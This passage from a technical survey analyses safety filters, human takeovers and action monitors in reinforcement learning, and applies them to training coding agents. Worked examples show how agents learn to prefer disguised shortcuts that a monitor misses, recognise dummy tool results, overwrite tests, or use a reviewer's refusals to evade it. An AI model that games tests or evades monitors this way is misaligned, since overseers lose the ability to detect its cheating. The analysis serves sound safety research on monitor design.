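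Even careful credit assignment does not stop an override from affecting the agent's memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to simulated drones that see only part of their surroundings and carry a learned summary of past observations. During an override, the summary keeps updating on manoeuvres the drone did not choose. It then holds less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision rises after the drone regains control. Giving the network information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74% in the best design, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights. A language model's context likewise retains the results of a substituted command, and those results can affect its later actions regardless of which action gets the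 credit in training.

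## Replacing an action without telling the agent

Robotics researchers have long used silent edits, because a robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself and its surroundings. Their usual tool is a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and changes the ones that could lead to a failure. They often call the filter a shield if its rules come from a formal specification.

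### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter has to account for more than an action's immediate result. A car at full speed ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Krasowski and colleagues therefore accept an action only if every state it could lead to still offers another safe action. For their experiments, they computed in advance a region of states that a controller can keep the machine inside despite bounded disturbances. At each step, the filter computes which states the proposed action could lead to and checks that they all lie inside the region.

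Masking applies this check to every available action before the agent chooses. It sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If a policy would accelerate 50% of the time, coast 30% and brake 20%, and accelerating is unsafe, the masked policy coasts 60% of the time and brakes 40%. A masked Q-learner also uses the maximum over only the permitted actions in its update. Masking suits agents with a short list of possible actions. For continuous commands, such as a motor's torque, the filter would have to specify the whole set of safe values. Krasowski and colleagues' method for this works only if that set is a box centred in the full range.

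Replacement checks only the action the agent proposes. A fallback controller, such as a braking routine, takes the least computation of any substitute because it requires only one known safe action, whereas a random replacement requires a set of safe actions to draw from. Some shields let the agent propose several actions. In a 2018 design that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the agent ranks its proposals and the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one, choosing at random only if none is safe.

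Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which it finds by solving a small optimisation problem. The replacement always lies on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that acting on the edge often left few safe actions for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row could quickly leave the agent with almost no safe choices. Small numerical errors also made some of the optimisation problems unsolvable, and the filter then needed a backup.

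### Action aliasing

Suppose a robot chooses its speed, and any speed above 4 metres per second would cause a collision. A projection filter lowers any faster choice to 4. The reward is 10 − (a − 3)², where a is the speed after filtering, so the best speed is 3.

| Proposed speed | Speed that runs | Reward | With a fixed penalty of 2 | With a penalty of 0.5 × (correction)² | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
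| 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 | Collision |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | Collision |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 | −3.5 | Collision |

If the training record assigns the reward to the proposed speed, proposals of 5, 7 and 9 all appear to be worth 9. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The filter maps several unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so they produce the same reward and next state. With more than one control, such as speed and steering, the filter maps all unsafe actions on the same line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set to one safe action. At a corner of the set, it maps a wedge of unsafe actions to the corner itself.

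The consequences depend on how the algorithm improves its policy. An agent that samples a wide range of speeds will sometimes propose 3, earn 10 and learn from the difference. Algorithms such as TD3 instead choose one action and adjust it by following the slope of a learned value function, the critic. An accurate critic assigns the same value to every speed from 4 upwards, so a policy that proposes 7 has no slope to follow.

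Some engineers build the projection into the policy network as its last layer and compute gradients through it, hoping the agent will learn about the filter more directly. A flat region remains, because a small change to a proposal of 7 still does not change the projected speed. Markgraf and colleagues proved that this design has the same optimal values as leaving the filter in the environment, and that the two produce identical updates for one family of algorithms with random policies. With TD3, however, leaving the filter in the environment gave clearly better results on three of four simulated control tasks, and several runs with the built-in projection failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues explain that a learned critic is never perfectly accurate, so it may keep a useful slope by accident, whereas the projection layer always removes that slope.

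The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, as in the fifth column of the table. It makes 5 score higher than 7 and 7 higher than 9, so the policy can learn to return to the safe range. A fixed penalty separates safe proposals from unsafe ones but doesn't rank the unsafe ones. With proportional penalties, or similar terms in the training objective, the built-in projection matched or beat the filter in the environment but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. But in a navigation task where the shortest path ran close to obstacles, the remedy slightly lowered the performance of A2C, which had done well without it.

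### What to record after a correction

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways to record a corrected step. The first records the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned. The second does the same but subtracts a penalty from the reward. The third records the executed action with its reward. The fourth makes two records, one of the proposed action with the penalised reward and one of the executed action with its reward.

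The study tested these records on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and keeping a drone that could move only in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. It trained five learners ten times each. Three were off-policy methods (TD3, SAC and DQN), and two were versions of PPO, an on-policy policy-gradient method, with continuous and discrete actions. None of the filtered agents left the safe region. Without a filter, the final drone policies of three of the five learners had safety violation rates of about 95%.

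After training, almost every combination balanced the pendulum without corrections. The main exception was PPO with projection and a record of the executed action, where the filter still corrected 76% of the steps in the continuous version and 28% in the discrete one.

The differences between the records were clearer in the drone task. The table shows the trained policies' average reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps on which the filter still had to correct them. PPO here is the version with discrete actions.

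| Record of a corrected step | PPO, random safe replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, random safe replacement | TD3, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.13, 2% | −0.34, 46% | −0.19, 12% | −0.25, 26% |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.11, 0% | −0.24, 2% | −0.21, 13% | −0.22, 26% |
| Executed action | −0.42, 82% | −0.44, 74% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 28% |
| Both | −0.38, 32% | −0.35, 16% | −0.21, 6% | −0.21, 28% |

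PPO did badly when the record contained the executed action. It treats every action in its data as a recent choice of its own policy, so recording the filter's choices credits the executed action without the weights that would account for the difference. The filter had to correct the resulting policies on most steps. TD3 can learn from another controller's actions, and the choice of record made little difference to its results.

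Averaged over all five learners, the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections with both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where possible, and advise recording the executed action only with off-policy methods. A simple fixed penalty was enough in their tasks, but they warn that other environments may need more careful tuning and that an agent could exploit a badly chosen penalty. They found that replacement with a fallback controller was simple to build and performed among the best. They recommend masking for discrete actions, and projection mainly for engineers who already have the constraints in a suitable mathematical form.

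Without a penalty, PPO learned to avoid corrections under random replacement but not under projection. A likely reason is that random actions fly a drone badly, so losing control for a step usually lowers the agent's reward and works like a small penalty. Projection executes an action close to the one the agent proposed, so an unsafe proposal reduces its reward very little.

Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a resting point that is also safe, so an agent that has learned the task well has little reason to propose unsafe actions. A coding agent that can earn full marks by overwriting the tests does have a reason to propose them, and these results cannot show which record would work best for it.

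### Removing the filter after training

Engineers often want to train with a filter and then run the robot without it. The filter may be too slow for the robot's onboard computer, or may need more accurate measurements than its sensors provide. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety the policy keeps without the filter.

Their filter uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from the nearest obstacle or wall. The robot may reduce this distance only at a rate proportional to what remains, so it must slow down as it gets closer. If a proposed velocity breaks this limit, the filter makes the smallest change that brings it within the limit. Yang and colleagues also tested an extra reward term that penalises the agent for how far its proposal breaks the limit and for the gap between the proposed and corrected velocities.

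A simulated robot was trained to reach a goal across a field of obstacles in four ways: with the filter, with the extra reward term, with both, or with neither. Each policy was then tested in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
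| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. This is reliance in the strict sense, because without the filter in training, the same robot would have learned to avoid more obstacles by hitting them. With the filter on, the filter-only policy had almost the same success rate as the policy trained with both, so a test with the filter on would not have revealed the problem.

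Most of the safety that remained without the filter seems to come from the reward term. Adding the filter during training raised success in unfiltered tests by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the chance variation of 1,000 test layouts. The advantage grew to about 4 points (91.7% against 87.6%) when Yang and colleagues trained and tested with random disturbances to the robot's velocity. The filter also prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. Yang and colleagues then used the combined method on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high with no filter running.

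The combination worked less well for teams of robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, each heading for the point opposite its start. A central filter corrected their joint actions during training but was removed for the test runs, because its computation grows with the size of the team. For 20 robots, one correction took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds.

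| Training under the filter | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| SAC with the CBF-RL reward term | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Learning from executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC with filter distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Executed actions with filter distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% |
| Filter distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% |

SAC, the soft actor-critic algorithm, learned the task perfectly but relied on the filter to prevent collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. Because of action aliasing, the critic overvalued unsafe proposals that the filter had always corrected. The filter also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained almost no examples of recovering from one. Without the filter, a robot's first mistake could therefore put it in a situation it had never seen.

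The method deals with the two causes separately. To avoid aliasing, it estimates values only for actions that ran, and trains the policy to imitate those that turned out better than expected. This cut the share of episodes with a collision from 98.3% to 8.0%. The method can learn from the executed action because it is off-policy. In the drone experiment, recording the executed action harmed PPO, which is on-policy.

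The method fills the gap in the data with filter distillation. It generates situations in which robots are about to hit something, computes how the filter would correct a simple goal-seeking controller in each one, and trains the policy to copy the corrected action. The robots don't act during this step, so none has to come close to a crash. In the three-robot test, every variant with distillation avoided collisions completely. When the same policies controlled 16 robots, both learners without distillation collided in every episode, while the variants with it collided in 2% to 13% of episodes. Distillation needs a filter that can supply a good action, so a classifier that only judges a language model's output would not work.

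The CBF-RL reward term reduced collisions here mainly by keeping robots from their goals, which barely a tenth of them reached. Gadipudi and colleagues suggest that every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something, so a penalty for approaching obstacles discourages every route. They tested the term with SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues had used PPO, so the algorithm may explain some of the difference.

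### Keeping the filter in place

A robot that always runs with its filter does not need to be safe without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the filter then need not reduce the robot's performance. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which corrects an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever.

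The proof shows that the best reward achievable in the filtered environment equals the best that a safe policy can achieve in the original one. A safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward in both environments. Any policy in the filtered environment behaves safely once the filter has corrected its actions, and a safe policy could produce the same behaviour in the original environment. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one, because the filter acts like a fixed part of the environment. In experiments with simulated robots, Oh and colleagues saw no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

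This result is compatible with the failures after the filter is removed, because the theorem covers only policies that run through the same filter as in training. The filter-only policy in CBF-RL succeeded 98.8% of the time with its filter on. The result is also compatible with action aliasing. In the speed example, 3 is the best choice with or without the filter, but aliasing can stop a particular algorithm from finding it, and the guarantee does not cover algorithms that may get stuck.

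The condition on the filter is harder to meet. A filter that rejects some safe actions may exclude the best policy, and one that misses unsafe actions may let the agent benefit from them. For many physical machines, engineers can at least approximate a perfect filter using a model of the dynamics, but nobody has an equivalent model of what counts as cheating on a coding task.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, apply a permanent filter to competing robots. Two four-legged robots face each other on a small field, and each tries to reach the other's touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force the robot into a failure. They then trained the playing policy with that filter on and kept it on during matches. The policy learned to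 play well with the filter's corrections, although it had no model of the filter and no penalty for triggering it.

In simulation, this method had the highest win rates against eight other safe-learning methods, including ones that penalised violations or ended the episode after one. It also worked on a physical robot playing against a human. Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to two-player games. With perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies in the original game, so no opponent who plays safely can exploit it. The guarantee assumes that the opponent commits to safe play, and the experiments used a learned approximation of the filter.

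The filter is built into such a robot, so relying on it is a reasonable design. Relying on a monitor works less well for language models, because developers may later run the same model without the training monitor or with a different one, and because current monitors make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit.

### The coding example with credit on the proposed action

Suppose the monitor in the coding task again replaces every flagged attempt with the trusted program's honest one, but the training record now credits the agent's proposal with whatever reward the substitute earns. If a proposal succeeds with probability s when it runs, and the monitor flags it with probability p, its average reward is

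(1 − p) s + 0.40 p = 0.40 + (1 − p)(s − 0.40).

| Proposal | Without a monitor | With silent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Open shortcut | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Disguised shortcut | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The open shortcut is still worth more than honest work, and the disguised shortcut is worth more than either. Replacement removes most of what the open shortcut earned, but an agent that gets caught is no worse off than one that worked honestly. Under the formula, better detection alone cannot make either shortcut worth less than honest work. Any shortcut that succeeds more than 40% of the time is worth more than honest work's 0.40 unless the monitor catches it every time. With 99% recall on both shortcuts, the open one would still be worth 0.406 and the disguised one 0.405.

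A perfect monitor would make all three proposals worth exactly 0.40, which is the most complete form of action aliasing. The theorem of Oh and colleagues implies that the monitor would not reduce the reward an honest agent could earn, since no honest policy can earn more than 0.40. But equal rewards would give the agent no reason to prefer honest work, and training would not remove any habit of cheating it started with.

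With the imperfect monitor and the same starting mix as before, training pushes the agent mainly towards the disguised shortcut, as the earlier comparison of credit rules showed. Training starts pushing the agent away from the open shortcut once the average reward passes 0.46.

By the time nearly every proposal is a disguised shortcut, a shortcut runs in 80% of attempts, up from 9%. The flag rate has risen only from 15% to 20%, so someone watching the flags would see little of the change. The monitor would have to catch 88% of disguised shortcuts to make them worth no more than open ones and so remove the incentive to disguise. Even then, the agent would prefer either kind of shortcut to honest work, though by a smaller margin.

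### Dummy results in language-model training

The Chinese company Z.ai used a silent edit when it trained its language model GLM-5.2 in 2026. The training system looked for cheating in the model's tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a file or use another program. When it detected cheating in a call, it blocked only that call, returned a dummy result and let the rollout continue.

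Intervening on a single call has several advantages over stopping or penalizing the whole rollout. A coding rollout can contain dozens of tool calls, most of them legitimate, and stopping it at the first bad one would waste the work already done. If the whole rollout received a reward of zero, a GRPO update would discourage the legitimate steps along with the cheating. A mistaken flag also does less harm if the model loses one call instead of the entire attempt. And after a block, the model can still solve the problem honestly, so training can reinforce that solution.

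That last benefit has a drawback if the blocked call stays in the record. In the earlier group of 16 answers, six passed and each received an advantage of +1.29. Suppose that in one of those six, the agent had tried to read the hidden answers, received a dummy result and then solved the problem itself. The update would make every token in that rollout more likely, including those of the blocked call. Trainers could leave the call's tokens out of the update, which would avoid reinforcing the call but wouldn't discourage it.

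A block may also handicap the model, because it uses up time and leaves a useless result in its context. In the coding example, let x be the chance of passing after a blocked shortcut. The open shortcut is then worth 0.1 + 0.9x, and honest work stays near 0.40. If x falls below about 0.33, the open shortcut is worth less than honest work. A modest handicap could therefore discourage open cheating, much as random replacement seems to have taught the drone to avoid corrections. But the disguised shortcut would still be worth at least 0.72, because the monitor misses it four times in five.

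Blocking immediately reduces successful cheating, even if the model learns nothing. A low rate of successful cheating during training therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 learned to stop cheating. It would help to measure how often the model attempted the blocked calls as training went on, and how it behaved on the same tasks when those calls worked (a later section describes how to run this test). Another useful check is whether the cheating moved to forms that the detector missed, as we would expect from the running example if the monitor's recall is uneven.

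The effect of a dummy result also depends on whether the model believes it. A robot's filter returns a real observation of a real action. A dummy result is false, and a language model can often check it against other evidence. For example, a directory listing might show a file of several thousand characters, while the command to read it returns nothing. A model may also come to recognise a dummy message that always has the same wording, or notice that only certain kinds of request fail.

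Training can unintentionally reinforce this recognition. A model that identifies a dummy result can stop relying on it and either return to honest work or look for another way to cheat. Either response may raise its chance of passing, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. The block is then no longer silent, because the model responds to the dummy result as it would to a refusal.

More convincing dummies would be harder to spot, but they could mislead the model about its task. A model that receives plausible but wrong file contents may write code to match them and fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. An honest attempt would be harmed in the same way if the detector flagged a legitimate call by mistake. Over many rollouts, the model might also learn to trust its tools less, and it would carry that distrust into ordinary use, where the results are real.

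## Refusing an action openly and penalising the attempt

A dummy result works only while the agent treats it as real. An open refusal does not have this limitation, because the agent can tell that its action did not run. The refusal can be a penalty, which changes the policy over many rollouts, or a message in the agent's context, which can change its next step. Experiments with games and robots have mostly used penalties, while coding agents in 2026 mostly receive messages.

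### Blocking and penalising in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) combined a block with a penalty. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. If the agent proposed an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person sent a safe action to the game and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

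Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A supervisor can prevent each of these at the last moment, without any skill at the game.

For comparison, other agents received the penalty but no block after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward available in an episode, so no reward could outweigh causing a catastrophe. The Space Invaders learner clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so its penalty could not be that large.

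Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker learned Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that received only the penalty caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling towards zero in any game.

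To find the reason, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent still proposed a catastrophe in Pong. After mastering the game, it did so about once every hundred episodes. The policy picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so chance could have explained this. The researchers tested this explanation by making the agent always take its most likely action and, separately, by switching off learning.

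| How the agent chose actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most likely | On | 0.079 |
| At random, by probability | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely | Off | 0 |

The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent was forgetting the penalties. An agent that has stopped attempting catastrophes also stops receiving penalties for them, and updates from ordinary play gradually overwrite what it learned. The probability that the Pong agent gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent used A3C, a policy-gradient method that learns only from recent play, so a learner that replays old records would probably forget less. The forgetting did no harm while the Blocker was in place, but without it the agent had to cause a catastrophe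 every so often to relearn to avoid them.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit. But after 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die in a part of the screen that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent was penalised only when it was blocked, so the deaths the Blocker missed brought no penalty, and the extra points reinforced them.

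The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The repair was quick only because the researchers had a count of deaths that did not depend on the Blocker's flags.

Repairs take more human time when they need new examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate this time by multiplying the time per label by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 contained one, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. An effective penalty therefore makes it harder to update the monitor.

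### Learning from a human takeover

Robots often learn from a person who takes over the controls when something goes wrong. The simplest method trains the robot to copy the person's corrections. But a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision demonstrates hard braking, when the better lesson is to avoid the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the takeover as the reward signal. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. There is no task reward, and an off-policy algorithm trains the robot to make takeovers rare.

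This lets a robot outperform its supervisor, because people can often recognise a mistake they could not correct well. In simulation, the supervisor usually stepped in when a separate value function rated the robot's action clearly below the supervisor's. On a one-legged hopping task, a supervisor that earned about 15% of an expert's score when it controlled the robot itself trained a policy that scored 108%. Copying the same supervisor's corrections with HG-DAgger, a standard imitation method, gave 25%. On a task where a robotic hand rotates a pen, RLIF averaged 78% with well-timed takeovers and 35% with random ones. With a person supervising a real arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

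The rule fails when a robot can avoid takeovers without doing the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a spacecraft whose supervisor took over only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

In their analysis, φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. Only the best policy avoids interventions if the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, but a great many policies, including useless ones, avoid them if the supervisor objects to just one action in one state. RLIF does not favour the useful policies among these. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in the limit, it acts like a learner that gets zero reward and is trained only to keep its behaviour varied.

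Their alternative, RIFT, starts from a prior policy π₀, for example one trained on demonstrations, and maximises

E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ)) ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices are from the prior's, and ω is a weight. The agent departs from the prior where the prior's choices trigger interventions and otherwise follows it. RIFT landed the spacecraft, and it did better than RLIF on two simulated walking and running tasks, especially when interventions carried little information. RIFT depends on the prior knowing something about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues used a prior trained only to avoid interventions, RIFT left that prior's success rate almost unchanged at about 50%. All the supervisors in their experiments were simulated.

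GRPO's penalty for distance from a reference model has a similar form, but language-model training usually also includes a task reward. A coding agent that avoided flags by doing nothing would get no task reward. The task reward creates the opposite danger, as in Road Runner, because the agent can still get it through any exploit that the monitor misses.

### Provoking takeovers and refusing to move

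Two driving studies show how sensitive the result is to the size and placement of the penalty. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had a person supervise a simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel. Their method, HACO, uses no task reward. It learns to value the person's action above the one it replaced, and it charges the agent a cost for causing the takeover:

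C = 1 − cos(agent's action, person's action).

Each action combines steering with acceleration or braking, so the penalty is 0 when the agent's action and the person's point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. It applies only at the first step of a takeover. Training took 50 minutes, and the person drove for about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps. The car had about 30 safety violations in that time, and afterwards it reached its destination unsupervised in 83% of tests on unfamiliar roads. The best standard reinforcement learner had a similar success rate, but needed a million steps and had more than 2,700 violations.

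When Li and colleagues removed the cost for takeovers, the car headed straight for the edge of the road, because it had learned its values from driving shared with a person who always took over there. This was an extreme form of reliance, and the car failed every test without the supervisor. With a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point. The researchers attribute this to human reaction time. A person may take over just after the car has begun to correct its own mistake, and a fixed cost then punishes the correction. The cosine cost is small in that case because the person's action and the car's are similar. The researchers ran each of these variants only once, but both failed completely. Even the successful version drove cautiously, because supervisors tend to slow the car down when they take over.

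Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, found another cause of the same reliance. In a preliminary test, they gave the agent a reward of +1 for each step under human control, intending to reward the person's good driving. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would keep driving. They could not give the replaced actions a matching reward of −1, because those actions never ran and the algorithm needs to know what state follows an action to update that action's value.

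Their method, PVP, sets the values directly. In each state where the person took over, it trains the value network to reduce

[ Q(s, person's action) − 1 ]² + [ Q(s, agent's action) + 1 ]².

Ordinary value updates with a reward of zero then spread these values to earlier states. PVP reached its destination in 86% of tests after 40,000 steps, but in only 22% without this spreading. The researchers also reran HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and it succeeded in 14% of tests. That was a single run with a different person, so the gap between 83% and 14% also suggests that these methods depend heavily on the supervisor.

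Newer work confirms that takeovers are an imprecise signal. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, and their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *Res-HIL* (2026) allows for the uncertain timing of takeovers by spreading the penalty over several steps before each one, with the largest share on the last step. It also penalises only the first few takeovers in an episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to wipe a whiteboard. The best version placed the penalty after the operator's initial adjustment to the robot and succeeded 80% of the time. A version that looked further ahead when estimating values succeeded 65% of the time, and moving its penalty to the start of the takeover lowered this to 50%.

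### Refusals with reasons in coding agents

A monitor can give a coding agent the reason for refusing its action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks Claude Code's actions before they run, except those that can do little harm, such as reading files or editing the project's own code. A fast first stage is biased towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about anything the first one flags. If the second stage also decides to block the action, the agent receives the reason as the action's result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if nobody is there.

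On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its way past a refusal.

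Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the classifier with people. Researchers showed one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers who were approving an agent's actions. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic reduced the miss rate on these from 12% to 7%. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a refusal.

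Other companies use much the same procedure. The reviewer in the code editor Cursor also explains each refusal to the agent. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted in about 7% of chats. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. It approves about 99% of requests, and OpenAI found that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewer than in manual mode. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex must respond to a refusal by finding a materially safer path or by stopping to ask the user.

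All three companies find that agents often recover from a refusal and continue safely within the same session. The published rates measure the reviewers' accuracy and the number of interruptions, so they do not show whether an agent trained on such sessions would propose fewer bad actions.

What the agent learns from a refusal depends on the reward. Suppose a developer trained a model with GRPO on sessions like these and rewarded only the final result. In one session, the agent proposes a dangerous command, reads the refusal, finds a safe alternative and completes the task. As with a blocked call that returned a dummy result, the update reinforces the dangerous proposal along with the recovery. In another session, the agent gets a variant of the refused command past the reviewer and completes the task. The update reinforces that variant just as strongly, regardless of the instructions in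 the refusal message. A trainer could avoid reinforcing the refused command by giving it its own negative advantage, but the variant that got through would still earn full credit.

Explaining a refusal can help or harm. An agent told that it may not delete remote branches without a clear request can learn a rule that applies to many other commands. The same explanation also reveals what the reviewer reacts to. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, found that a monitor's verdicts, when left in a model's context, can help the model evade that monitor.

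When Cursor trained its Composer model, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Cursor found that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which carried no penalty. An agent penalised for refused commands could learn the same habit. Asking is often the right response to a refusal, but if questions never lower the reward, the agent will ask too many.

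### The coding example with open refusals

Suppose the monitor in the coding task now refuses every flagged attempt, and the attempt ends there. A refused attempt earns −λ, where λ is the penalty. With s and p again standing for the chances of success and of a flag, the average reward is

(1 − p) s − λ p.

| Behaviour | Silent replacement | Refusal, no penalty | Refusal, penalty of 1 | Refusal, penalty of 5 |
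|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Open shortcut | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −4.40 |
| Disguised shortcut | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.52 | −0.28 |

Even without a penalty, a refusal means the open shortcut earns less reward than honest work, because an agent that gets caught no longer receives the reward for the trusted program's work. The disguised shortcut still earns the most reward, both with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.

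With no penalty, the monitor would have to catch 58% of disguised shortcuts to make them worth no more than honest attempts. With a penalty of 1, a disguised shortcut is worth 0.9 − 1.9p, where p is the fraction the monitor catches. If it catches 30%, the shortcut is worth 0.33, which is less than an honest attempt.

Trainers can also keep the monitor as it is, with 20% recall on disguised shortcuts, and raise the penalty. Once the penalty exceeds about 2.3, a disguised shortcut is worth less than honest work. A penalty of 5 clearly deters the shortcut, but false alarms reduce the average value of an honest attempt from 0.38 to 0.13. This matters if the agent can also do nothing, which earns 0 and never triggers a flag. With a penalty of 5, an honest attempt is worth less than 0 on any problem the agent solves less than 26% of the time. With a penalty of 1, that threshold is only about 5%.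 An agent under the heavier penalty would learn to give up on hard problems, much as the car with the fixed cost learned not to move. A later section covers experiments with language models that measured how penalty strength affects this balance.

The early updates can look better than the final result. With a penalty of 1 and the usual starting mix of 80% honest attempts and 10% of each shortcut, the average reward is 0.236. Honest attempts earn more than that, so the first updates raise their score by 0.075. The disguised shortcut's score rises by only 0.028, and the open shortcut's falls by 0.104. As open shortcuts disappear, the flag rate drops from 15% to about 7%. But the average reward then lies between 0.33 and 0.52, so honest attempts earn less than average and the disguised shortcut begins to replace them. The flag rate climbs again, reaching 20% if the agent ends up using only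 the disguised shortcut.

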